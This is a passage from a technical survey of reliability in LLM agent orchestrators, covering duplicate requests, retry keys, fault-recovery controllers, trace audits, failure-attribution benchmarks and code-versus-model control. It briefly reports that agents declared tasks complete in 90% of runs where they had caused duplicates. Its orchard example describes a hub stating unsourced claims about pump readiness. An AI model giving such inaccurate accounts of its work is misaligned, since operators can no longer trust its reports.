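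When a check can show whether a request arrived, the better models almost always make it. But if the request is still on its way, the model checks, finds nothing and resends, and the original then arrives as well, creating a duplicate. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of this fault, at 25%. In one published run, it asked a human operator for help instead of resending.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a request times out and the service accepts no keys. The request may have vanished, or it may take effect in an hour. Until then, every check gives the same result either way. A model that always completes the task when the request has vanished must resend at some point, say after ten minutes. It will then also resend after ten minutes when the request is only delayed, and the original will take effect 50 minutes later. In general, a model that always resends within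 a time T will duplicate any request that takes longer than T to arrive.

Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 49.9 simulated minutes. With keys available for every action, 92% of runs produced exactly one effect, and the average run took less than a minute.

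The models also timed their waits badly. In all 123 cases where a model waited at least a minute before resending, it still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of these cases involved services whose records take a few minutes to show new actions. The models allowed for that lag but counted it from the error, before the action had taken effect.

Having no way to check was safer than having an unreliable one. Frontier models duplicated 13% of the actions they could not check, compared with 28% to 31% of those they could check but not protect with a key. When they could not check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. The operator was simulated and always knew the answer.

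### Who should guarantee exactly one effect

Developers could leave the job to the language model, the surrounding software or the tool. Li estimated each one's share of the variation in duplicates that a statistical model could explain. For faults that a check can settle, the choice of language model accounted for 53% of that variation and the tool's design for 30%. For other faults, the tool's design accounted for 81% and the choice of language model for 8%.

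Replacing the software around the model made little difference to the rate of duplicates, which was between 26% and 30% for three commercial agent programs and a minimal loop. But software that automatically retries failed requests reduced the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before the model could check anything.

A protective layer can also backfire. Li's "guard" checks before allowing a retry and tells the model that it will do so. When requests were still on their way, the guard raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate from 50% to 71%. Neither the guard nor the model could detect the delayed request, and the model asked the operator in only 3% of these cases, down from 12% without the guard. The guard did help a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which achieved exactly one effect in 76% of runs with it and 59% without it.

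Changing the tools worked best. When every service accepted keys, models attached them in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% without any other change. In the runs with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key caused one. The model made up a new key for two other retries, and both caused duplicates. The tool should therefore accept keys, and the surrounding software should attach one to the first attempt and keep it for every retry.

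Li's rates do not measure how common duplicates are in practice, because Li simulated the services and chose which faults to plant. Li also added the experiments with waiting and with keys on every service after registering the study's original plan.

Removing the instruction to act exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could settle. The models reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate, so a person reading the final report would rarely learn of the problem.

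### Faults that a retry cannot fix

A safe retry may still be useless. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in a staged calculation. The table shows how often the final answer was still right, with 30 runs for each figure.

| Planted fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan approval | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
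| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A more capable model did not solve the problem. Opus 4.8 recovered from a few cases of conflicting outputs but did worse than Haiku 4.5 on ambiguous instructions. Retrying after polluted context or premature action only delayed detection, because the fault was still in the prompt.

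Having a reliable value to compare with did help. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct result of the previous stage and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. When it could make corrections but had no correct value, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary agent. For a hub, a fresh reading or the sensor flags could serve the same purpose. Asking the hub to look for its own mistakes without new information would probably achieve little.

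In these experiments, one model handled every stage, and the researchers wrote the faults into its prompt. A system with separate specialists might recover more often, since a specialist could still have the right value.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

If faults differ this much, software should choose a remedy to fit each one. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a controller that monitors for signs of trouble, classifies the likely fault, picks a remedy from a fixed list and checks the result. A budget limits the number of attempts.

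They tested it on 100 simulated tasks. The success rates below cover only runs in which a fault occurred.

| Fault | Controller's remedy | Retry only | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Pause and retry, then try another tool | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | Use another tool or plan around it | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| Malformed output | Request corrected output | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | Request the rest or use another tool | 59.0% | 89.7% |
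| Changed data format | Repair the request | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Outdated information | Fetch it again | 73.1% | 100% |
| Contradictory evidence | Consult an independent source | 85.7% | 100% |

Over all runs, including those without a fault, the controller succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for making a new plan from scratch. The controller's advantage was largest when each method had only one attempt at recovery. It then succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for retries and 88.2% for new plans. With five attempts, all three exceeded 99%. Classifying the fault seems to matter, since removing that step lowered the controller's success rate from 99.3% to 95.7% in runs where faults were possible.

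Retries worked much better here than in *OrchestraBench*, even for outdated information. This is probably because Suresh Babu and Agrawal's software decided separately for each attempt whether to plant a fault, so a retry could succeed by luck, whereas Chen and colleagues left the fault in place. Retrying makes sense when the cause may have gone away, as with a brief network problem, but not when the wrong information is still in the hub's context.

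Some faults produce no error. When tools returned plausible but wrong results, the controller gave an undetected wrong answer in 17.6% of runs with its final check off and in none with it on. The check probably worked this well because each simulated task came with a known answer and clear criteria for success. In a real orchard, there would be no known answer to check against.

The main experiments used no live language model, and the controller's list of remedies covered every kind of fault that the researchers planted. In a smaller test with a live model, simple retries, new plans and the controller each succeeded in all 30 runs. When the final check was turned off, one run out of 30 failed. The results support matching remedies to known faults, but they do not show how the controller would handle a fault that its list did not cover.

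### A supervisor that steps in when needed

A language model can judge cases that fixed rules cannot, but having one review every step would be slow and expensive. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes a compromise called SupervisorAgent. Simple rules check for errors, repetitive behaviour and very long tool outputs, and a second language model intervenes only when one of these occurs.

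The supervisor can respond to an error by correcting the information, offering advice or starting a separate investigation. If an agent repeats itself, the supervisor can suggest another approach or approve the repeat, so a repetitive search that is making progress can continue. A gate that blocks every exact repeat could stop such a search. If an output is long, the supervisor writes a shorter version.

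On the GAIA research questions, an agent system running on GPT-4.1 used 29.7% fewer tokens with the supervisor, including the tokens the supervisor itself used. Accuracy stayed at 50.9%.

Little of this saving seems to come from stopping repeats. The saving fell to 16.0% when the researchers turned off the shortening of long outputs, but rose slightly, to 31.1%, when they turned off the advice on repetitive behaviour. Accuracy fell to 48.5% without that advice, so it may still have improved the answers, but the difference is only about four questions out of 165. The researchers do not report how many repeated calls the supervisor prevented.

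Shortening outputs too much, however, could make an agent overlook something it needs. The researchers found that seemingly useless details, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that the text had been cut off, helped agents decide what to do next. A supervisor that shortened the pump monitor's report to "pumps checked", for instance, would leave out the broken pump.

The supervisor also added an average of just under a minute and a half to each task. A grower planning for the night could accept that delay, but ENWAR's hub could miss hundreds of readings in that time.

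## Audits of the recorded calls

An auditor who reads the trace after a run can take hours, compare hundreds of runs and notice problems that no rule anticipated, whereas a gate has to judge each call before it takes effect, sometimes within milliseconds. The audit comes too late to correct that run, but it can show how often a hub makes each kind of mistake.

### What the log has to contain

Some logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs with such logs. They concluded that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong.

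Their own collection of failed runs, TraceElephant, stores much more. For each run, it includes the task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design. For each step, it includes the agent's full input and output, and every tool call with its arguments, result and status. The researchers hid parts of this record from an automated investigator and counted how often it still found the cause of the failure.

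| What the investigator could read | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the run as a whole | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

To replay a hub's decision, an auditor needs these items in particular:

- the specialists on offer at that moment, with their descriptions, in the order the hub received them
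- the upstream policy's recommendation
- each call, with its time, its arguments and the returned value or error
- the hub's stated reason
- the version of the model, its prompt and its settings

Without the first item, the auditor cannot tell an omission from an outage. The order also matters because it seemed to change what the model did in Yin's door task. TraceElephant has no separate field for a trained policy's recommendation, so the auditor would have to find it in the text of the hub's input.

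An auditor can use the logged return values to rerun a decision on the same facts. If the orchard's hub called the forecaster again at 10:05, it would get a new forecast, but software can supply the 9:05 forecast from the log instead. The auditor can then change one thing, such as the recommended start time, and see whether the plan changes. When Chen, Wang and colleagues let their investigator rerun the system from a suspected step, it identified the right step 33.3% of the time, up from 30.3%.

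### A right answer from a faulty run

Suppose the orchard's hub plans for another cold night and leaves this record:

| Time | Entry in the log | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | Three specialists on offer; recommended start 1 a.m. | Nothing wrong |
| 9:05 | Forecaster, tonight: dangerous cold from 2 a.m. | Nothing wrong |
| 9:06 | Forecaster, tonight: the same forecast | A redundant call |
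| 9:07 | Bud classifier, photograph 14: error, file not found | No reading of the blossom |
| 9:08 | Plan: start at 1 a.m.; "blossom half open, both pumps ready" | Two claims with no source; no call to the pump monitor |

The blossom happens to be half open and both pumps work, so the plan is right and the trees survive. The plan would get full marks on a test that scored nothing else. On a night with a broken pump, the same process would produce the same plan, and the grower could lose the crop.

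A log that listed only the names of the specialists called would hide the bud classifier's error.

### A common list of failures

Auditors need common names for faults before they can compare systems. The best-known list is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They worked with six expert annotators to study seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, and listed 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results.

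They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.88. Cemri and colleagues also reached 0.88, but they developed the list through repeated studies of agreement, so new annotators who had only the finished definitions might agree less.

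MAST includes step repetition, which covers many redundant calls, and mismatches between reasoning and action, which cover some false justifications. It also includes premature termination, which could cover an omission if the hub finishes before it has called every tool it needs.

MAST suits hubs fairly well because its examples came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out this shared setup, but its own list includes a failure that MAST lacks, "undiscovered capability", which seems close to leaving out a useful specialist. Under MAST, an unexplained override would probably count as ignoring another agent's input, but that label would not separate a careless override from one with a good reason.

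### Defects that a successful run can contain

*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) audits coding agents for faults in how they work, whether or not they finish the task. It defines 11 defects in four groups: context management, tool use, workflow organisation, and consistency among the tools. Two people labelled each of 200 runs, and a third settled their disagreements. Software then searched the runs for the same defects. The five defects below are the closest to a hub's failures. Precision is the share of the software's findings that the human labels confirmed, and recall is the share of the labelled defects that the software found.

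| Defect | Meaning | Human agreement (κ) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate step | A very similar call, with no real change in between | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Long chain | A run that keeps growing without consolidating its progress | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Dead step | A result that affects nothing afterwards | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Tool call chain | A loop of calls, such as A, B, A, B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
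| Weak tool | A suitable tool that the model rarely uses | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The software calculates a score for each defect and reports the defect if the score reaches a threshold and no exemption applies. Duplicate steps are exempt if they rerun a check, run a command whose result changes over time, or are part of intended batch processing. The software therefore does not report a duplicate step when an agent edits a program and runs the same tests again, or when a hub fetches the new forecast at 10:05.

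The annotators used exemptions more often for duplicate steps than for any other defect, at a rate of 8%. He and colleagues found that removing the exemptions caused more false alarms for duplicate steps, but they do not give the number.

The software's scores may be somewhat too high. According to the table's caption, they cover all 200 runs, which would include the 80 that the researchers used to adjust the thresholds.

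Of the 11 defects, repeats were the easiest for people to agree on. Weak tools were the hardest for both people and software, as expected for a failure that leaves no entry in the log. The weak-tool label also describes a pattern across many runs, attributed to the tool's name, description or interface, so it would not identify the one night when a hub skipped the pump monitor.

He and colleagues then compared 11 combinations of agent software and language model. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, 0.742 out of 1, and the lowest rate of "fragile success", 10.8%. OpenCode with Qwen3 Coder Plus had the worst score, 0.648, and the highest rate, 20.2%. The researchers never define "fragile success" exactly, but it seems to mean finishing the task through a poor process.

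Auditing the process hardly changed the ranking. The printed table shows one combination falling two places when the ranking takes the process into account, but it also puts two combinations in fourth place for outcomes. Based on the outcome scores, the falling combination drops only one place, and it was only 0.001 ahead of the combination that overtook it. Someone choosing between products would learn little more from these scores than from success rates. A developer could learn more, because the separate results for each defect show what to fix.

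### Rules, people and language models as judges

Fixed rules work well when a program can make an exact comparison, such as between two calls, between a trace and a list of required specialists, or between an answer and a computed reference, as in the welding study. They produce the same result every time and take almost no compute. But they cannot be used to judge whether an operator's note was a good enough reason to override a policy.

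People can make that decision, but they are slow and they disagree. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts identify the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. TraceElephant's annotators initially disagreed on some labels, with agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale similar to kappa.

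A language model can read prose as a person does, at far lower cost. Cemri and colleagues built a language-model judge to apply MAST to more runs than people could label. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.1 graded other models' explanations of failures from 1 to 10, using human explanations as the reference. The models ranked in much the same order when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading.

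That result makes the choice of judge less worrying, but it does not show that the grades are right. All three judges could favour a fluent explanation over a correct one, for example, and comparing their grades would not reveal this.

An audit of a hub could sensibly use rules to count repeated calls, missing calls and unexplained overrides. A language model could then flag overrides with doubtful reasons, and a person could review them. The person should also review some overrides that the model did not flag, to find out what it misses.

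### Naming the agent and the step at fault

When a run fails, developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed automating this work and released their labelled failures as a benchmark called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest one:

t* = the first step t at which correcting the mistake makes the run succeed

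Their formal definition also assumes that every later step is adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this would make the first mistake decisive, even a harmless one. On the orchard's first night, the repeated forecast at 9:06 would count as the cause of the damage, because it was the hub's first mistake. The human annotators avoided this problem by looking for the most serious mistakes.

TraceElephant instead attributes a failure to the step where it became inevitable. If a forecaster makes an error and the hub, which is supposed to check forecasts, misses it, Who&When's rule would assign the failure to the forecaster, while TraceElephant's would assign it to the hub. Results on the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, and a hub's share of the blame depends partly on which rule the auditor chooses.

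In 2025, the best results on Who&When were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4% of the time on short runs (nine steps on average). Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long runs (29 steps on average), at 39.3%.

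Claude Opus 5 named the agent most accurately, scoring 66.7% on short runs and 82.1% on long ones. Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents than steps. The long runs all came from one system with five agents.

The percentages imply that the tests contained only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Opus 5 on long runs by only one run. Zheng and colleagues did not test any GPT-6 model, so the best current systems may do better.

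Small models seem to contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to go through short runs step by step, it named the right step 12.7% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state found it 47.6% of the time. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a system on a model's internal states. It beat the strongest earlier method in their comparison by 5.7 percentage points on the short runs and 9.2 on the long ones. Both approaches need labelled failures for training, and people have to supply many of the labels.

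An investigator also does better if it knows the correct answer to the original task. In TraceElephant, the rate of finding the right step fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the investigator didn't have that answer. A developer testing a system usually has the answer, but someone investigating a failure in daily use may not.

### Planted errors and natural ones

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy, but only on errors that researchers planted. It uses a small program, trained on labelled failures, that compares the words and word fragments in each step and picks the step most likely to contain the error.

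| Test | Origin of the errors | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Natural | Language models of the time | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs, October 2026 | Natural | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs, October 2026 | Natural | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, April 2026 | Natural | Investigator that can rerun the system | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, November 2026 | Natural | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
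| CatchBench, November 2026 | Natural | RecordRoute | 37.5% |
| Who&When Pro, November 2026 | Planted | RecordRoute | 90.9% |

Planting an error can leave cues unrelated to the error itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such cues in Who&When Pro. In another collection, ALFAgent, no reasoning appears after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

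Duan and colleagues' results suggest that their program uses such cues. When they masked the content words in Who&When Pro, the program still found the right step 86.8% of the time, so it was probably responding to the form of the text. It also did poorly on agent frameworks that were not in its training data, finding 49.0% of the errors, while always picking the last step found 49.4%.

The program can still save an auditor time on natural failures. In CatchBench, where runs average about nine steps, the three steps it ranked most likely included the right one 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for three random steps. An auditor could read the program's three steps first and go through the rest only if they found nothing in them.

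An auditor can detect a skipped specialist by comparing the recorded calls with a list of required calls, even if nobody can determine which step made the plan fail.

### Ten runs of the same request

An audit of one run can mislead, because the same request may go differently the next time. Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any differences between runs came from the models.

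For each pair of runs, Yagubyan compared the order of the tools:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

A change means adding, removing or replacing one tool. If one run calls the forecaster, the bud classifier and the pump monitor, and another calls only the first two, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

Consistency averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for their arguments, measured by overlap. The models mostly chose the same tools and varied the details, such as the wording of a search. Vague requests made both less consistent. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so an automated test should compare the calls rather than the text.

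Success was clearly linked to differences in the sequence, but not to differences in the arguments. Tasks with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the others. This link partly reflects the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so skipping one tended to lower both similarity and the success rate.

Yagubyan suggests checking only the first two calls of each run, because 60% of the differences began there. But the tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged three calls, so the first two made up most of a typical run. Checking only two calls might miss much more in a run of 30. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figures may not apply to current hubs.

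Consistency is also no guarantee of quality. A hub that skipped the pump monitor every night would score a perfect 1.

Two runs can also reach the same point by different routes, so Yan and colleagues compare runs by what the system has learned at each stage rather than by its exact actions. In the orchard, one milestone would be "pump status known", which a hub could reach by calling the monitor or by reading the grower's note from that evening. An auditor would then look only at the runs that never reached that milestone.

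### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a hub skips a required specialist in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no omission in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a hub's omission rate is 1%, the chance that it completes 300 runs without an omission is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is even lower if the rate is higher, so after 300 runs without an omission, an auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

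A quick approximation for larger tests is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs. Small tests establish much less:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the welding study, each of the three Claude models was right on all 18 attempts at the main tasks. By this calculation, each model's average failure rate on those tasks could still be as high as 15%. One failure in 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need about 470 runs with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

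The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the hub decides. At a 1% failure rate, a grower who plans once a night for 30 frosty nights a year would expect a failure about once every three years. ENWAR 3.0 makes a decision every 300 ms, or 12,000 an hour, so the same rate would mean 120 failures an hour. To show that it fails less than once an hour, its designers would need about 36,000 decisions without a failure.

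The system would make that many in three hours, but they would not be independent because the scene barely changes in 300 ms. Thousands of decisions on a quiet road may amount to a single test. The designers would need to spread their sample over different streets, weather and sensor faults. The grower's 300 test runs should likewise include nights with a broken pump, a missing photograph and an outdated forecast.

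The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If a detector finds only 85% of repeated calls, as ProcCtrlBench's does for duplicate steps, the upper bound on the true rate after 300 runs without an alarm is about 1.2%. With the 52% recall for weak tools, the bound would be about 1.9%.

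## Whether a language model should decide the calls

The surest way to stop the orchard's hub from skipping the pump monitor is to have a short program make the calls instead of letting the hub decide. The program could call the forecaster, the bud classifier and the pump monitor once a night. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that developers should write such a program whenever a task has a known structure.

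### The argument for ordinary code

Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent's work contains two kinds of step. Looping, branching, ordering steps and stopping are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. Summarising a page or judging whether a check passed has no single correct output.
2. Programming languages carry out the first kind perfectly. A loop written to run eight times runs eight times, however long the task is.
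3. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, including its decisions about what to do next, so each decision has some chance of being wrong.
4. These chances accumulate over a run. A better model makes errors rarer but can't guarantee a correct run.

They conclude that a program should control the order of the steps, how often they repeat and when they stop, and should call the model only for the second kind of step. In their example, the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model in charge might fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or finish early, all errors that a three-line loop would avoid.

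Qi and colleagues give no figures for the fourth premise, but the arithmetic is simple. If each decision is right with probability q and errors are independent, all n decisions are right with probability qⁿ. With 99% accuracy, the chance of getting all 50 of 50 decisions right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Accuracy per decision | 4 decisions | 50 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 61% | 0.004% |
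| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.5% | 90% |

A short run is unlikely to contain an error, but a system that repeats short runs often will still make many errors. If ENWAR 3.0's hub made four decisions per interval at 99.9% accuracy, about 48 of the 12,000 intervals in each hour would contain an error.

Qi and colleagues also object to how much text a hub has to process. When the model does the scheduling, the software sends it the whole history at every turn so that it can work out where it is in the task. In their design, a call receives the context of the calls that led to it, plus short summaries of finished work, so the length of its input depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps the run has taken. A summary can lose details, but this doesn't affect the program's record of which pages it has fetched.

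### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 61% is correct only if errors are independent, always spoil the result and are never repaired.

If errors are not independent, an average error rate of 1% per decision over 50 decisions could produce any success rate from 50% to 99%. If no run had more than one error, half of the runs would contain one. If the errors all fell in the same runs, one run in a hundred would be wrong at every decision and the other 99 would have no errors. GPT-4.1's failures in the welding study were closer to the second pattern, since most came from repeatedly loading welds in bulk, and changing one setting removed them.

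Shared habits also limit what a vote among copies of a model can achieve. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave a new branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If three copies of a hub share a tendency to skip the pump monitor, they will probably all vote for the faulty plan.

The calculation should count only harmful errors. Fetching the first web page twice wastes a few seconds, but leaving out the fifth spoils the report.

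Models can also repair their mistakes. If the hub corrects 80% of its harmful errors, the 1% chance of an error per step becomes a 0.2% chance of an uncorrected error, and the success rate over 50 steps rises to about 90%. Qi and colleagues reply that each retry is another sampled decision, so self-correction reduces errors without guaranteeing anything. That is true of a model checking itself, but a gate written in code can guarantee some things, such as a call to every required specialist, while leaving the model in control.

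Code guarantees only that the program does what the programmer wrote, including any mistakes. The model's judgements inside the loop can still be wrong. If each of the eight summaries is right 99% of the time, all eight are right only about 92% of the time, even if the loop itself has no mistakes.

Qi and colleagues support their argument with results on OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a coded loop, scored 86.8% with at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps.

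Those two scores do not seem to cover the same tasks. The agent targets three categories, but the leaderboard's overall scores must include others, because Sonnet 4.6 beats Kimi K2.6 in all three and still has a lower overall score. Comparing the categories separately is fairer, and the coded version leads in each:

| Category | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 in a coded loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
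| Tasks across several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

Qi and colleagues did not test their own agent with the language model controlling the loop, so some of their agent's lead may come from better prompts or tools.

### What a script cannot foresee

A script works only for requests that someone anticipated. Suppose the grower writes, "The pickers arrive at six on Thursday. Will the sprinklers still be on?" Unlike ordinary code, a language model is good at working out that this calls for Thursday's forecast and a planned stopping time, and probably not for a photograph of the blossom.

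Conditions can also change in ways the programmer didn't consider. Suppose the forecaster's supplier switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit without warning. A forecast of 28 now means a dangerous frost, but the script treats it as a hot night and leaves the sprinklers off. A hub might flag 28 as an error after a week of forecasts near zero, though it could also miss it. The script can't catch the error unless someone wrote a check for implausible temperatures.

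Qi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not dispute that a model may better direct exploratory work with no known structure, such as brainstorming or open-ended research.

A short script could answer every task in the welding study. The language model helps by translating a technician's question, such as "which of these is the most worn?", into a rule that a computer can apply. It adds nothing to the loop over eight welds, where GPT-4.1 failed.

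The value of letting a language model decide the calls depends on how varied the questions are. If technicians ask the same six questions every morning, six scripts would answer them faster and without sampling errors, but nobody can write scripts in advance for technicians who ask new questions all day. Even then, a tool could accept a list of welds and return all their labels, so the model would only have to choose the tool and interpret the result.

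ENWAR 3.0 is closer to the first case. The same questions about the beam, the blockage and the handover come up every 300 milliseconds, and nobody types a new request. A program could make the routine calls and use the model only when something unusual arrives, such as an engineer's note.

### Sharing control between a model and a program

One compromise is for the model to write a complete plan, which code then carries out. This replaces 50 sampled decisions with one sampled plan, which a person or a gate can inspect before it runs. Qi and colleagues object that if the plan is wrong, the code will still carry it out as written. The code also can't respond to surprises unless the plan includes instructions for them. For example, it would stop at the first worn weld only if the plan contained that condition from the start.

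Another compromise is a fixed workflow that asks the model for a judgement at marked points. For the orchard, it might look like this:

```text
forecast = forecaster(tonight)
blossom  = bud_classifier(latest photograph)
pumps    = pump_monitor()
start    = recommended start time

if the grower has left a note:
    ask the model: does this note rule out the start time, and why?
    if yes: ask the grower to confirm a new time

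print start, forecast, blossom, pumps
ask the model to explain the plan
```

This program never repeats a call or leaves out a specialist. An override can happen at only one point, and it requires a reason and the grower's approval. The model could still write that both pumps are ready when one is broken, but the monitor's real result would appear directly above that sentence.

The drawback is that the program is rigid and calls all three specialists even when the night will be warm. A programmer could add a line to skip the other two above a certain temperature, but each such line adds an assumption that could be wrong.

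Qi and colleagues' own design is less rigid than this. Their program can prompt the model to choose the next stage and act on the answer, or let the model choose each step of an open-ended search up to a fixed limit. Both are sampled control decisions, which Qi and colleagues warn against in their third premise. The program restricts the number of these decisions and the model's options, but a loop that prompts the model for every next step is close to an ordinary hub with a limit on its calls.

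### Hubs trained on cost and correctness

Developers can also leave the model in control and train it to choose its calls better. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter hub that can call search engines, code tools and other language models, some much larger than itself.

The hub attempts each task several times. A wrong answer earns nothing. For a right one, the software scales each measure, such as cost or speed, from 0 for the worst attempt to 1 for the best, multiplies it by the user's weight for that measure and adds the results. Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1 and cost and speed 0.5 each:

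| Attempt | Cost | Time | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 60 s | Right | 1 + 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.36 |
| B | $0.30 | 30 s | Right | 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.30 |
| C | $0.02 | 10 s | Wrong | 0 |

Like other penalties for calls, this reward could teach a hub to drop a check that rarely matters. Su and colleagues reduce that risk in their synthetic training tasks by counting an attempt as a success only if it makes all the required database changes, and by removing tasks that need no action.

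On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the trained hub scored 37.1% to GPT-5's 35.1% and was 2.5 times as efficient. On a test of customer-service tasks, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps but did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these results don't show whether a small trained hub would beat the best current models.

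Training also changed where the calls went. *ToolOrchestra* gives these shares for calls to four other models:

| Hub | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 32% | 66% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 73% | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Trained hub | 33% | 33% | 27% | 6% |

GPT-5 mostly called its own smaller version, while Qwen3-8B mostly called the strongest model available. The trained hub spread its calls more evenly. It also scored higher at lower cost, although an even spread alone doesn't prove that the choices were good.

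Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained a hub, called a puppeteer, to pick the next agent at each step. Its reward is the quality of the result minus a penalty that grows with each step. With large models as the agents, the average score on four tests rose from 0.689 to 0.773 during training, and the hub learned to stop sooner. With small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two of the four tests.

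Dang and colleagues also ran AFlow, which searches for a good workflow and writes it as code. With Llama-3.1-8B carrying out the steps in every case, AFlow averaged 0.536, the untrained puppeteer 0.507 and the trained one 0.615. Freedom to choose the next step helped only after training improved the choices. However, the puppeteer had an advantage in this comparison because its decision-making part starts from a 70-billion-parameter model. Its runs were also only about four steps long by default, so they are a weak test of whether errors accumulate.

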